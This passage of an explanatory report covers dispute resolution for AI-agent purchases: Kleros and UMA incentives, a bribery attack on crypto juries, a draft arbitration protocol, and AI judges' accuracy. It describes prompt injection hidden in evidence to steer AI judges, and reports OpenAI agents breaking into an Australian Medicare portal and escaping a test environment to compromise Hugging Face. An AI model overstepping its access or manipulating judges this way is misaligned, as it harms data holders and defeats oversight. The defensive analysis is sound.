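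Suppose three jurors each stand to earn a $10 fee and to lose a $20 deposit, and Ana deserves her refund. (These sums are invented, but the payment rule is Kleros's own.) A juror's earnings depend on the other two:

| How the other two vote | Juror votes "refund Ana" | Juror votes "pay the hotel" |
|---|---|---|
| Both "refund Ana" | +$10 | −$20 |
| One each way | +$25 | +$25 |
| Both "pay the hotel" | −$20 | +$10 |

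In the middle row, the outvoted juror loses $20, and the two winners split that and the $30 in fees.

The payments depend only on agreement, so a juror who expects the other two to vote for the refund should do the same. Everyone voting honestly for the refund is therefore an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by changing their vote alone. Everyone voting for the hotel is also an equilibrium, so jurors choose the true answer when they expect the others to choose it.

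That is a problem when the truth is hard to find. Suppose the hotel's agent told Ana's agent plainly that the rate was non-refundable, but the message is deep in a long log. One juror finds it and thinks each of the others has a 30% chance of finding it and voting for the hotel. On the payments above, she would earn an average of $1.60 by voting for the hotel and $13.60 by voting for the refund, so she has a financial reason to ignore the message.

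Appeals help here because the last panel's answer determines who gets paid in every round. If she expects the hotel to appeal and point to the message, she should vote for the hotel. If the other two jurors vote the wrong way and the appeal succeeds, she collects all $30 in fees and both lost deposits, for a total of $70. Lesaege and colleagues call this the "lone voice of reason" effect.

They also work out when reading the evidence pays. If the other jurors read it, a careful juror earns on average

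(f + D)(1 − (1 − p)^M) − D − e

where f is the fee, D the deposit, M the number of jurors, p the chance that a careful reading gives the winning answer, and e the cost of the effort. With p at 90% and e at $4, a careful juror makes about $6 a case, while one who flips a coin loses about $3.35. But if guests win 70% of these disputes, a juror who always votes for the guest without reading anything makes about $3.30. Raising the deposit to $40 would turn that into a loss of $1.15 and hardly change what the careful juror earns.

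### A bribe that costs three dollars

Suppose the hotel wants to keep Ana's $840 and makes the jurors an offer. Anyone who votes "pay the hotel" will get $31 if the refund wins and $1 if the hotel wins. A smart contract can hold the bribe money and check the votes once the jurors reveal them, so they don't have to trust the hotel to pay.

| How the other two vote | Juror votes "refund Ana" | Juror votes "pay the hotel" and takes the bribe |
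|---|---|---|
| Both "refund Ana" | +$10 | +$11 |
| One each way | +$25 | +$26 |
| Both "pay the hotel" | −$20 | +$11 |

Voting for the hotel now pays a juror more in every row. If all three jurors vote for it, the hotel wins and owes them $3 in total, without ever paying the $31 that made the offer attractive. Cryptocurrency researchers call this a p + epsilon attack because the briber promises a juror's normal payoff (p) plus slightly more (epsilon).

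A juror who expects an honest panel to overturn the result will want a larger bribe. If the other two jurors accept the bribe, voting honestly could earn her $70 and accepting it would cost her $20, so the hotel would have to promise her over $90. On an appeal panel of seven, it would have to promise each juror over $210 by the same reasoning, or about $1,470 in all, which is a lot to risk for $840. But the hotel pays these sums only if it loses, and it might win if the appeal jurors accept its offer too.

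Ana would also have to pay for the appeals. At $10 a juror, the panels of 7, 15 and 31 would cost $70, $150 and $310. Kleros allows outsiders to fund a side's appeal for a chance to win money from the other side's backers, which could help her if her case looks strong. Kleros also instructs appeal jurors to look for evidence of bribes. Many people wouldn't cheat a stranger for a dollar, even if the table shows they would gain by it.

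### UMA and challenge bonds

UMA, another blockchain system, avoids most votes by accepting an answer unless somebody puts up money to challenge it. The betting site Polymarket uses UMA to decide who won. A Polymarket share pays $1 if its owner was right about an event and nothing otherwise.

According to Polymarket, someone proposes the outcome and posts a bond, typically $750. Anyone can then dispute the proposal within two hours by posting the same amount. A dispute leads to a new proposal, and if someone disputes that too, UMA token holders debate for a day or two and then vote for about two more. The whole process takes four to six days.

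The Block's *UMA’s oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties* reports that under a 2025 change, only approved addresses may propose resolutions. Polymarket still describes proposing as open to anyone. The initial list had 37 addresses. Some belonged to employees of Polymarket and of Risk Labs, the company behind UMA, and the rest to users with more than 20 proposals and over 95% accuracy.

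Disputes are rare on Polymarket. In *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026) counted 558 disputes among 140,582 events up to October 2025, or about 0.4%. Bloomberg's figures are higher, perhaps because it counts differently. According to Outlook Money's *How Nine Crypto Wallets Influence Billion Dollar Polymarket Disputes*, Bloomberg found nearly 2,000 disputed contracts in a year, with 230 in April 2026, up from 79 six months earlier. The April contracts had over $1 billion in trading volume, an average of more than $4 million each. Volume overstates the amount at stake because the same share can be traded many times, but these disputes are still far larger than Ana's.

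Nine wallets hold half the voting power among more than 6,400 addresses that voted over three years, and they were on the winning side almost every time, CryptoRank reports. Many voters also have money on the result, which would disqualify a juror in an ordinary court. *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026) reports that a *Wall Street Journal* analysis linked at least 60% of active voters to Polymarket accounts.

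Token voting is safe only if corrupting a vote costs more than the attacker could gain. In 2025, a market on whether Ukraine's president would wear a suit drew $242 million in trades, while all UMA tokens were worth $95 million, according to The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves*. That leaves a thin margin of safety, though it doesn't prove that anyone bought the result.

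### Did Strategy sell its bitcoin in time?

In one Polymarket contract, people bet on whether Strategy, a company that holds large amounts of bitcoin, would sell any by May 31, 2026. On June 1 Strategy disclosed that it had sold 32 bitcoin for about $2.5 million between May 26 and May 31. People who had bet "Yes" thought they had won.

The same day, Polymarket added a note to the market: "Confirmation achieved outside of the market's time frame does not qualify." Traders challenged two proposals to resolve the market as "No", and the question went to UMA's token holders. By then, trading volume had passed $60 million, according to The Defiant's *$85M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale* (2026). "Yes" shares cost 12 cents even though the sale was public knowledge, so traders were evidently now betting on the vote rather than the sale.

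The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026) reports that 98.6% of the voting power went to "No" on June 3. One trader claimed to have lost $500,000 after Polymarket kept the market open on June 1. Another argued that the platform had applied an unwritten rule after people had placed their bets.

Such a lopsided vote is weaker evidence that "No" was right than it looks, because UMA's voters, like Kleros's jurors, have a reason to side with the expected majority, and Polymarket had told them all in its note which answer to expect. Polymarket's policy is that a clarification can't change the fundamental intent of a question. The real dispute is whether the note did, and the voters weren't well placed to resolve that because their job was to apply the rules as Polymarket had written them.

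The token vote determined the payout, but it didn't keep the dispute out of court. Two traders who lost sued in a New York court on July 3. They allege breach of contract and deceptive practices, and want the $1 a share they say they won, according to The Block's *Two traders sue Polymarket over disputed resolution of Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026).

The procedure seems to have changed little since. *Polymarket Tests Protocol V2 for More Complex Prediction Markets* (Smith, 2026) reports that in October Polymarket was testing a new version of its system with "modular oracles". These might make it easier to replace UMA. But in early December another market went to final review after two challenges, according to *Polymarket Puts Bitcoin (BTC) Contract on Satoshi Wallets Into Final Review* (EconoTimes, 2026).

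### A lease in Mexico

Kleros and UMA can move only the money a contract already holds. The winner needs a court to collect anything else, such as the extra $260 for Ana's last-minute room. A Mexican court has enforced an award based on a Kleros ruling, but a human arbitrator had signed that award.

The case began with a lease between two individuals. Their contract provided for an arbitrator who would send the dispute to Kleros and put its decision into his own award, as Wolters Kluwer's *Arbitration Tech Toolbox* explains. The award had to be in writing, with a date, a place, and the arbitrator's name and signature. The landlord started arbitration in 2020. The Mexican courts enforced the award on May 28, 2021, according to *The Conundrum of Enforceability of Blockchain Arbitration*. Asialaw reports that the losing side was ordered to comply and that the authorities could use force if it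 did not.

Kleros' *How to Enforce Blockchain Dispute Resolution in Court?* presents this as the first time a Mexican court enforced an award that rested substantially on such a tool. That is fair, but the court enforced a conventional award. Under the New York Convention of 1958, courts in more than 170 countries must enforce foreign arbitral awards, with a few exceptions. Many of these countries base their arbitration law on a UNCITRAL model that requires arbitrators to sign the award and, unless the parties agree otherwise, give reasons. A bare Kleros vote has no signature and no obvious place of arbitration, and nobody can check whether an anonymous juror has a stake in the outcome. A post on Oxford Faculty of Law Blogs (2026) sets out an argument that crowdsourced decisions like these are not arbitral awards.

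The Mexican arrangement could probably work elsewhere if both sides had clearly agreed to it and could present their case. A court might still object that the arbitrator had let anonymous jurors make his decision, though the parties had asked him to. The arrangement would be harder to use with consumers, because some countries won't hold them to an arbitration clause they accepted before the dispute arose. It would also add a human arbitrator's fee, which could easily use up the $260.

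### Ana's room before a jury

If the contract still held Ana's $840 in May, Kleros might suit her quite well. British Columbia's tribunal takes months to close a small claim, while the jurors in an example from Lesaege and colleagues get three days to vote. It wouldn't matter if Ana and the hotel were in different countries, and she wouldn't have to collect the money afterward. The question also suits a jury. Under contract law, the answer would depend on what a normal traveler understands by "flexible", and jurors who earn money by predicting each other's answers have a reason to consider that ordinary meaning.

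Jurors would be less reliable at interpreting the hotel's linked terms or judging whether consumer law overrides them. They choose their own courts, and the fear of losing a deposit is the main deterrent to choosing a subject they don't know. An appeal can make this worse because it may go to a more general court. Kleros tells appeal jurors who lack the necessary skills, such as knowledge of Korean in a dispute over a Korean translation, to uphold the earlier ruling unless they see signs of an attack.

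Ana might also never learn why she lost. A court's policy can require jurors to justify their votes, but a smart contract can't distinguish a real explanation from random text. Lesaege and colleagues proposed a separate court to punish jurors who break such rules. Without reasons, the hotel's staff wouldn't know whether to stop using the word "flexible", and other guests would learn little from Ana's case.

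Much would depend on who wrote the contract, because a hotel that wrote it would choose the court, the number of jurors and the possible outcomes. The Strategy dispute suggests that the parties should fix the rules at booking, for instance by storing a hash of the cancellation terms and stating what happens if the agent's messages contradict them. Galaxy Research made a similar recommendation for betting markets.

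UMA's method would be cheaper when nobody disagrees, so it is more suitable for a $3 data purchase, where even one juror's $10 fee is too much. For the room, the hotel could propose "no refund due", and the answer would stand unless Ana challenged it. If she had to risk a $750 bond to win $840, a challenge would be worthwhile only with at least about a 47% chance of success, ignoring any reward for being right. With a $25 bond, she would need about 3%. The two-hour challenge window would have to be much longer, or her agent would have to watch for the proposal and recognize it as wrong.

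The jurors could make the provider of Ana's own agent pay for a mistake only if the provider had put up a deposit that they controlled or had agreed to arbitration on the Mexican model.

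## Can AI systems file, argue and decide these disputes?

Paying people to judge small disputes is expensive, even at $10 a juror. An AI model could read the messages and cancellation terms in Ana's dispute within a minute, probably for less than a dollar, and her agent could collect the evidence and file the claim. That might make even a complaint about a $3 purchase worth deciding. The same automation would also let a dishonest party file huge numbers of claims, or test many versions of its evidence to find one that the AI judge wrongly accepts.

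### The Agent Dispute Resolution Protocol

A valid signed record doesn't prove that a purchase was what the principal asked for. In *ADRP*, Stone (2026) claims that every earlier design for agent commerce assumed it does. That is a little unfair to AP2, but the distinction is a good basis for a procedure.

The proposed Agent Dispute Resolution Protocol divides the two kinds of question between software and arbiters. Software checks whether a signature is valid, whether a permission had expired and whether the agent broke a limit that a program can test. Arbiters handle disputes about meaning and quality, using acceptance criteria that the buyer set before paying. One criterion for Ana's room could be a cancellation deadline of June 1 or later. If her mandate did not cover cancellation, the dispute would go to arbiters.

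A dispute passes through these stages:

1. **Flagged.** An agent that detects a problem can alert its principal. This step is optional and starts nothing by itself.
2. **Filed.** The principal files the claim and pays a fee. Agents can't file.
3. **Assigned.** A random draw picks arbiters from an approved list.
4. **Evidence open.** Each side submits its files.
5. **Under review, then ruled.** The arbiters sign a decision to pay the seller, refund the buyer or split the money.
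6. **Settled.** Whoever runs the escrow carries out the decision.

A claim can also end because the principal withdraws it or misses a deadline. The lowest tier of purchases settles at once and allows no disputes. The other two work like this:

| | Middle tier (up to $1,000) | Top tier (any amount) |
|---|---|---|
| Time to file | 72 hours | 14 days |
| Who decides | A panel of AI arbiters | Human arbiters, with optional legal review |
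| Time to rule | 4 hours | 24 hours |
| Filing fee | 10% of the price, from $1 to $100 | 10% of the price, from $50 to $1,000 |
| Time to appeal | 12 hours | 48 hours |
| Escrow hold | 7 days | 21 days |

Filers who win get the fee back. Those who lose get half back if they brought new evidence and nothing if the claim was frivolous. An appeal costs one and a half times the original fee, and its result is final. The arbiters can only divide the money in escrow.

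The draft gives two conflicting rules for when arbiters miss their deadline. In its table of settings, the buyer gets a refund, but the text recommends holding the money and appointing another panel. Holding the money is better, because with an automatic refund a buyer could win by flooding the arbiters with work.

Nobody has adopted the protocol as a standard. Stone, whose company SwarmSync.AI would choose the first arbiters, submitted it on September 4, 2026, as an individual Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can send to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many of the internet's technical standards. The draft expires in March 2027. It calls for a 90-day trial before launch, so the protocol has no record to judge yet.

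Ana couldn't use it anyway, because the first version covers only dealings between US businesses. If her employer had booked the room, the 72-hour period might be a problem. It seems to start at delivery, and if the hotel's confirmation in January counts as delivery, it would run out months before anyone tried to cancel.

In the draft's worked example, a small business asks its agent for a $250 hotel room in Portland, and the agent books one in Maine instead of Oregon. The agent flags the problem, and the business files a claim with a $25 fee. An AI panel finds the instruction ambiguous and splits the $250, giving $175 to the business and $75 to the hotel. The business also gets half its fee back.

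This result is strange because the hotel supplied the room that the agent ordered, yet it loses most of the price while the confused agent's provider pays nothing. The panel cannot make the provider pay because only the two principals are parties. The example also assumes that the agent reports its own mistake, but a provider that might have to pay for such mistakes would have little reason to build an agent that reports them.

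### A stake and a matching bond

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper by Google DeepMind researchers, describes agents that hire other agents. The hired agent puts a stake into an escrow contract before starting. The contract treats the job as successful unless the client challenges it within a set period and posts a bond equal to the stake. If software can't settle the challenge, a panel of human experts or AI agents decides who loses their money.

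The amounts in this example are invented because the proposal gives none. A client's agent pays $200 to have a contract checked, and doing the job properly costs the worker $120. After a challenge, the loser's deposit covers the panel's $20 fee, and the winner gets the rest.

Suppose the stake and the bond are $50 each. A client who wins a challenge gets back the $200 plus $30 from the worker's stake, making them $230 better off than if they had stayed silent. A client who loses is $50 worse off, so a challenge is worthwhile if the chance of winning is at least 18%. An honest worker earns $80. A worker who skips the job keeps $200 if nobody successfully challenges it and loses $50 otherwise, so cheating earns less than honest work if clients successfully challenge it more than about 48% of the time.

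| Worker's stake | Client's bond | Chance of winning that justifies a challenge | Chance of getting caught that deters cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $50 | 18% | 48% |
| $200 | $200 | 34% | 30% |
| $200 | $20 | 5% | 30% |

Raising both amounts deters cheating, but it also deters complaints, especially from clients who can't spare $200 while a panel deliberates. Dropping the matching rule, as in the last row, keeps the deterrent without that barrier, but leads to more weak challenges that honest workers would have to answer. Tomašev and colleagues raise a version of the affordability problem, warning that safety could become a luxury good, and argue that all users should get a minimum level of reliability.

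If the worker had subcontracted part of the job to a third agent, the client would still claim against the worker, and the worker would then have to recover the money from the subcontractor. An error discovered after the challenge period affects only the worker's reputation.

### How well do AI judges decide?

Wen and colleagues tested AI judges on 259 disputed Polymarket questions that UMA's token holders had already settled. They put each question to five language models that could search the web, and told the models to use only information from before the vote. They asked each question three times and counted the majority answer.

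| Model | Agreed with the final result | Gave the same answer all three times |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 89.6% | 87.6% |
| Qwen Max | 89.2% | 96.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.0% | 95.8% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o Search Preview | 71.4% | 86.1% |

Newer models would probably score higher, but it's not obvious how meaningful a high score is. The score measures agreement with token holders, some of whom had bets on the result, so a model that was right when they were wrong would lose points. The models were told to ignore later news, but nothing stopped them from reading it, and some may have found reports of the outcome. If most disputed questions ended in "No", a program that always answered "No" would also do well, but Wen and colleagues don't give the score for such a program.

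The models were much worse at predicting disputes. The best model was given the rules of 549 questions that people later disputed and 549 that they didn't, and it sorted 57% correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Wen and colleagues conclude that disputes come mostly from messy events and conflicting reports, and that the wording of the rules gives little warning. Disputes over a hotel listing might be easier to predict, since "flexible" beside a non-refundable rate is a visible contradiction.

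Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, tested whether legally irrelevant facts would affect GPT-4o's decision in a simulated war-crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. They varied how sympathetic the defendant was, which was legally irrelevant, and whether the lower court's decision fitted precedent, which was relevant. Sympathy influenced the human judges and precedent had no clear effect on them, while GPT-4o followed precedent regardless of sympathy. People may reasonably want some sympathy from a criminal court, but for a refund claim GPT-4o's approach looks like an advantage.

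Irrelevant factors can sway models too. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) had models pick the better of two answers, then swapped the order. With the standard prompt, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders only 65% of the time. GPT-4 is long out of date, but the test takes so little compute that it could be run on every dispute. An AI judge could decide the dispute twice, once reading Ana's case first and once reading the hotel's first, and pass it to a person if the verdicts differed.

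### An AI arbitrator for construction disputes

The best-known AI arbitrator doesn't decide cases on its own. According to the American Arbitration Association's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025), it takes construction disputes between two parties who agree to use it and rely on documents alone. The association trained it on past awards from its construction cases.

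The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* describes a process in which the parties first check the software's summaries of their claims and evidence. The software then analyzes the main issues and drafts an award, which a human arbitrator revises and issues. The parties never see the analysis or the draft, so the loser can't tell how much the arbitrator changed, even though *AI Arbitrator* says the process "is not a black box".

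The system had not produced an award as of March 2026, partly because both sides have to consent, according to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026). The association has since cited "early results" of 20–25% faster resolution and savings of at least 35%, without giving the number of cases. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) reports that the association had estimated cases would take 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75. That would be a cut of 40–50%, more than the early results show, so the savings are still rather uncertain.

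Having a human arbitrator also helps an award survive a court challenge. In April 2026 a Quebec court annulled an award in which an AI tool had invented every legal citation. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) explains that the court accepted the use of AI to assist with the decision but not to drive it. In the United States, law professor Amy Schmitz told Bloomberg Government that courts might not enforce an award that no human had approved.

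California has gone further with a law, signed on September 30, 2026, that bars arbitrators from delegating "any part of their decisionmaking process" to generative AI (GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026) reproduces the text). The law firm Reed Smith (2026) thought an earlier version of the law would keep the association's tool out of California arbitrations. Software that analyzes the issues and drafts the award does seem to do part of the deciding, though the association can answer that a human makes every decision. Another law professor, David Horton, suggested to Bloomberg Government that a complete state ban might conflict with federal arbitration law.

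For now, a decision by AI alone is most useful where nobody needs a court to enforce it. A booking site that holds Ana's $840 can refund it on a model's advice, and its complaints desk probably isn't an arbitrator under California law. An escrow contract can also pay out based on an AI ruling, though the loser might still sue.

### A judge built on a party's model

Suppose Ana's agent and the AI judge run on the same model. If that model tends to read "flexible" as refundable, the judge will probably find her agent's reading reasonable, and the hotel won't get an independent opinion. The judge may also favor writing that resembles its own. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found signs of such a preference.

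Adding judges reduces errors only if they make different mistakes. If each of five judges is wrong 12% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong in about 1.4% of cases. If all five are copies of one model and make the same errors, the majority is still wrong 12% of the time.

To reduce this problem, Stone recommends choosing arbiters from several model providers, watching for pairs that rule suspiciously alike, and comparing a random sample of rulings with those of an independent panel. A marketplace could also exclude any model that either party's agent uses, which the draft doesn't seem to require. These measures wouldn't remove the problem, because companies train their models on much of the same text. A mixed panel's error rate would probably fall between 1.4% and 12%.

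### Evidence written to steer the judge

A hotel could hide a sentence in its cancellation terms that tells any AI judge reading them to rule for the hotel. Sellers in Magentic Marketplace used the same technique, called prompt injection, on AI shoppers. Tomašev and colleagues list prompt injection among the ways a worker could cheat the AI systems that check its work.

Parties can also slant evidence that looks honest. The American Arbitration Association sells a Resolution Simulator that uses one side's papers to predict how an arbitrator might see a case. It can help people settle or drop a hopeless claim. But a party with a good copy of an AI judge could rewrite its statement hundreds of times and submit the version that scored best. Choosing the judge at random from several models would make this harder, because the party wouldn't know which one to practice on.

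Structured evidence gives an attacker fewer ways to manipulate the decision. If a dispute depends only on the dates in the mandate and the checkout, a program can compare them, and no hidden instruction can alter the result. The case file could also omit the agents' explanations of their choices, which are unreliable anyway.

However, the judge has to read the messages to interpret "flexible", and those messages may contain instructions. The marketplace could have one model extract the sentences about cancellation and show only those to the judge. It could also rerun the case without a suspicious passage. If removing a sentence unrelated to refunds changes the verdict, a person should review the case. A clever attack might get past both checks, which is a reason not to let AI judges decide large claims until they have a longer record.

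### Claims by the million

Free filing is dangerous if sellers who don't respond lose by default. Suppose an agent provider files a claim on each of a million $20 purchases, at a cost of one cent per claim. If sellers fail to answer 2% of the claims and win all the rest, the provider's customers collect $400,000 for $10,000 in costs. If each claim required a $2 deposit, refunded only to winners, the same scheme would lose $1.96 million in deposits.

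The Agent Dispute Resolution Protocol's fee works similarly. It is 10% of the price, so a claim that would count as frivolous if it failed is worth filing only if it has at least a 9% chance of winning. The fee has a $1 minimum, which raises that threshold to 25% on a $3 purchase and would deter some honest buyers too.

The protocol would also limit each principal's disputes to 0.5% of its transactions in the past 30 days. Taken literally, this means a principal would need 200 transactions in 30 days to file one dispute. That might suit a company whose agents buy all day, but it would shut out almost every consumer. Requiring the principal to file would limit disputes less severely, though principals can appoint a delegate in advance, and the draft doesn't require the delegate to be human.

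Bulk filing can be legitimate. In 2020 a federal judge ordered the delivery company DoorDash to arbitrate individually with about 5,000 couriers, as its own contracts required, even though the fees came to more than $9 million. If a hotel's agent misdescribes 1,000 rooms, the hotel should face 1,000 claims. A marketplace could group claims about the same message, have a panel decide a few of them carefully and apply the result to the rest. The guests would then share one deposit, and those who hadn't noticed the problem could get refunds too.

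### When should a person decide?

Europeans already have some rights to human judgment. Under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, someone affected by a fully automated decision can generally ask for a human to intervene if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. It's unclear whether refusing an $840 refund is significant enough to qualify. The Digital Services Act also bars online platforms from relying solely on automation to handle users' complaints about removed content.

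The main argument for a wider right is that AI errors repeat. A tired human might get only Ana's case wrong, but a model that misinterprets "flexible" may do so in every case, and an appeal to another copy of the model won't help. A human reviewer could find the fault and have the marketplace reopen every case it affected. A person can also notice when the form doesn't cover a case, for instance because the hotel had closed.

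eBay's 60 million disputes a year give an idea of the cost. Assume that a review takes ten minutes and a reviewer costs $30 an hour, or $5 a case:

| Share of disputes that a person reviews | Annual cost | Full-time reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $15 million | About 280 |
| 100% | $300 million | About 5,600 |

The average dispute involves about $100, so reviewing every case would cost 5% of the sums involved, and reviewing one in 20 would cost 0.25%. A right to human review therefore looks affordable for a claim like Ana's, perhaps with a small deposit that she gets back if the reviewer changes the result. For $3 purchases, reviewers could check a random sample instead. On eBay's scale, even one in 1,000 would be 60,000 cases, enough to reveal any common error.

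All of this assumes that reviewers disagree with the AI when it is wrong. Tomašev and colleagues warn that people tend to rely too much on automated suggestions, and that too many requests for approval lead them to agree without looking. The human may then have no real control and serve mainly to take the blame. A reviewer with ten minutes and a well-written draft would be under the same pressure to agree.

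It would help if reviewers reached their own view before seeing the AI's answer, though that takes longer. A marketplace could also measure the problem by mixing deliberately wrong drafts into their work. If reviewers approved 70 out of 100 of those, Ana's right to a human decision would protect her very little, and the marketplace would do better to pay for fewer reviews and allow more time on each.

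## Who compensates people harmed outside any transaction, or by someone who cannot pay?

Ana can ask for her $840 back because she paid it. If the hotel's agent won her booking by falsely claiming that the inn next door had bedbugs, the inn lost a sale but made no payment that could be reversed. It has no card issuer to complain to, no contract with the hotel and no money in escrow. Only compensation would help, and to get it the inn has to find out what happened, identify whoever is responsible, prove a legal wrong and hope that the wrongdoer can pay.

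An agent can also intrude on strangers without buying or selling anything, as one of OpenAI's did in Australia in June 2026.

### The Medicare data portal

The agent was assigned to research medical spending and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Early on June 19 it tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal run by Services Australia, and retrieved both public and non-public data. Services Australia is the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the timeline, using documents that a minister tabled in parliament.

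OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by August 12, after reviewing billions of past agent runs. On September 10, 83 days after the breach, the company emailed Services Australia's address for security tips from the public. Staff first saw the message the following afternoon, and the prime minister's office learned of it nine days after it arrived. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had first wanted to understand more of the facts. He also agreed that the breach might otherwise have gone undiscovered, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). In its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, the prime minister's department (PM&C) found both the timing and the method of disclosure inadequate.

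OpenAI's agents accessed data in at least five federal and state government websites, but it is hard to name a person they harmed. OpenAI told Services Australia it had found no evidence that the model reached patient records or other personal information. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct effects minor. If that is right, the main loss was the cost of investigating and repairing the agencies' systems, which taxpayers bear unless OpenAI covers it. OpenAI apologized in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and offered to help strengthen Australia's cyber defenses.

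Suppose the agent had copied patients' records. Australian law would have given a patient several routes, none of them easy:

| Route | What the patient would need | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint to the national privacy commissioner, about OpenAI or Services Australia | A breach of the Privacy Act involving her personal information | It is free but can be very slow |
| Court claim for serious invasion of privacy, available since June 2025 | An intentional or reckless invasion | OpenAI describes the breach as unintentional |
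| Negligence claim | Carelessness and a recognized kind of loss | Distress alone is usually not enough |
| Government scheme for defective administration | A mistake by Services Australia, such as ignoring a known flaw | Payment is discretionary |

Complaining to the commissioner can lead to compensation. In February 2014 the immigration department accidentally published personal details of more than 9,000 people in detention. In January 2021, almost seven years later, the commissioner ordered it to compensate nearly 1,300 of them, with amounts ranging from A$500 to more than A$20,000 for the worst harm. Those people at least knew about the leak, whereas a Medicare patient couldn't have complained to anybody before OpenAI sent its email.

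Australia's planned reforms concentrate on prevention and punishment. The government wants a regulator that can impose significant penalties, and it is considering a "failure to prevent" offence for companies that don't take reasonable steps to stop their models causing harm. Fines wouldn't compensate the people harmed. OpenAI won't face criminal penalties over the June breach, according to a Guardian report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The Digital Duty of Care described in GovTech Review's *Government's AI safety priorities announced* would make AI companies build in safety and address potential harm. This duty could help outsiders more than fines would, if the eventual law lets them sue companies that breach it.

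### Negligence and data-protection claims

The usual claim between strangers is negligence, which, like Moffatt's claim against Air Canada, requires a duty of care, carelessness and a resulting loss.

Suppose a traveler's agent, hunting for a cheaper room, breaks into a guesthouse's booking system and deletes a week of reservations. The guesthouse loses $6,000. It could sue the traveler, but she gave an ordinary instruction, so the agent provider is the more promising defendant. In a 1947 case about a loose barge, the US judge Learned Hand suggested that leaving out a precaution is careless if

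B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the chance of the harm it would prevent and L is the size of that harm. Say the provider could stop its agents from running commands on strangers' servers for $20,000 a year. If leaving this out creates a 10% yearly chance of $500,000 in losses, the expected loss is $50,000 and the provider should have paid for the precaution. The trouble is that the guesthouse doesn't know any of these numbers, and the provider holds most of the records that would reveal them.

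Providers now have a harder time arguing that nobody could have foreseen a break-in. *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access*, an article by the law firm Sparke Helmore, recounts that an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI reported this in July. By October, according to Information Age, OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations worldwide about security incidents involving misaligned agents, which act in ways their users didn't intend.

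Many courts, including most in the United States, restrict negligence claims between strangers for purely financial loss. The guesthouse might avoid this limit by arguing that its deleted records are damaged property, though courts disagree about whether data counts as property. The inn has no damaged property, so it would have to sue for injurious falsehood, a claim over untrue statements that hurt a business. It would usually have to show that the hotel knew the bedbug story was false or didn't care whether it was. As in *Quoine*, there may be no person who knew, unless the hotel had already received a complaint.

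People whose personal information is leaked can claim compensation more easily in Europe. Article 82 of the General Data Protection Regulation covers distress as well as financial loss, and in 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the harm needn't reach any minimum level of seriousness. But the claimant still has to prove some harm. In a 2024 case about information that strangers had collected from Facebook, Germany's highest civil court accepted that losing control of one's data can be enough, and suggested that €100 might be a suitable sum. Hiring a lawyer to recover €100 isn't worthwhile, so such claims make sense mainly when many people bring them together.

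### The revised EU Product Liability Directive

A person injured by a defective product doesn't have to prove carelessness. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, extends this rule to software, whether it runs on the customer's device or in the cloud. It covers products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026, and the 1985 directive still covers earlier ones.

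A claimant needn't have bought the product, but she must show that it was defective and that the defect caused her damage. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, she can generally sue its importer or authorized representative instead. A court can order the defendant to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the defendant refuses. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can also presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the damage, if the claimant shows that this is likely.

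These rules suit claims about AI quite well, but the directive covers only certain losses, and only for human beings:

| Harm caused by a defective agent | Covered? |
|---|---|
| It switches off a heating system and a tenant falls ill | Yes, as personal injury |
| It wipes the family photos on someone's home computer | Yes, as destroyed private data |
| It deletes a guesthouse's reservations | No, because the data was for professional use |
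| It books a non-refundable room for $840 | No, because the loss is purely financial |
| It leaks a medical record | Not for the loss of privacy alone, but a resulting medically recognized psychological injury is covered |

The directive therefore won't help the guesthouse, the inn or Ana. It also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. A company that builds a commercial agent from such software is still responsible for the finished product, so the exclusion mostly affects people who run free tools themselves.

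In September 2022 the European Commission proposed a second measure that might have helped with some of these gaps, an AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused what the AI did. National law would still have determined which types of loss could be compensated, and in some countries these include financial loss. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and it did so that October. A guesthouse in the EU now has to rely on its own country's rules on fault and proof.

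US courts disagree about whether software is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims go ahead against the maker of a chatbot that a teenager had used before his suicide. That case involved a death, so it is little help to people who have lost only money.

### Whose agent was it?

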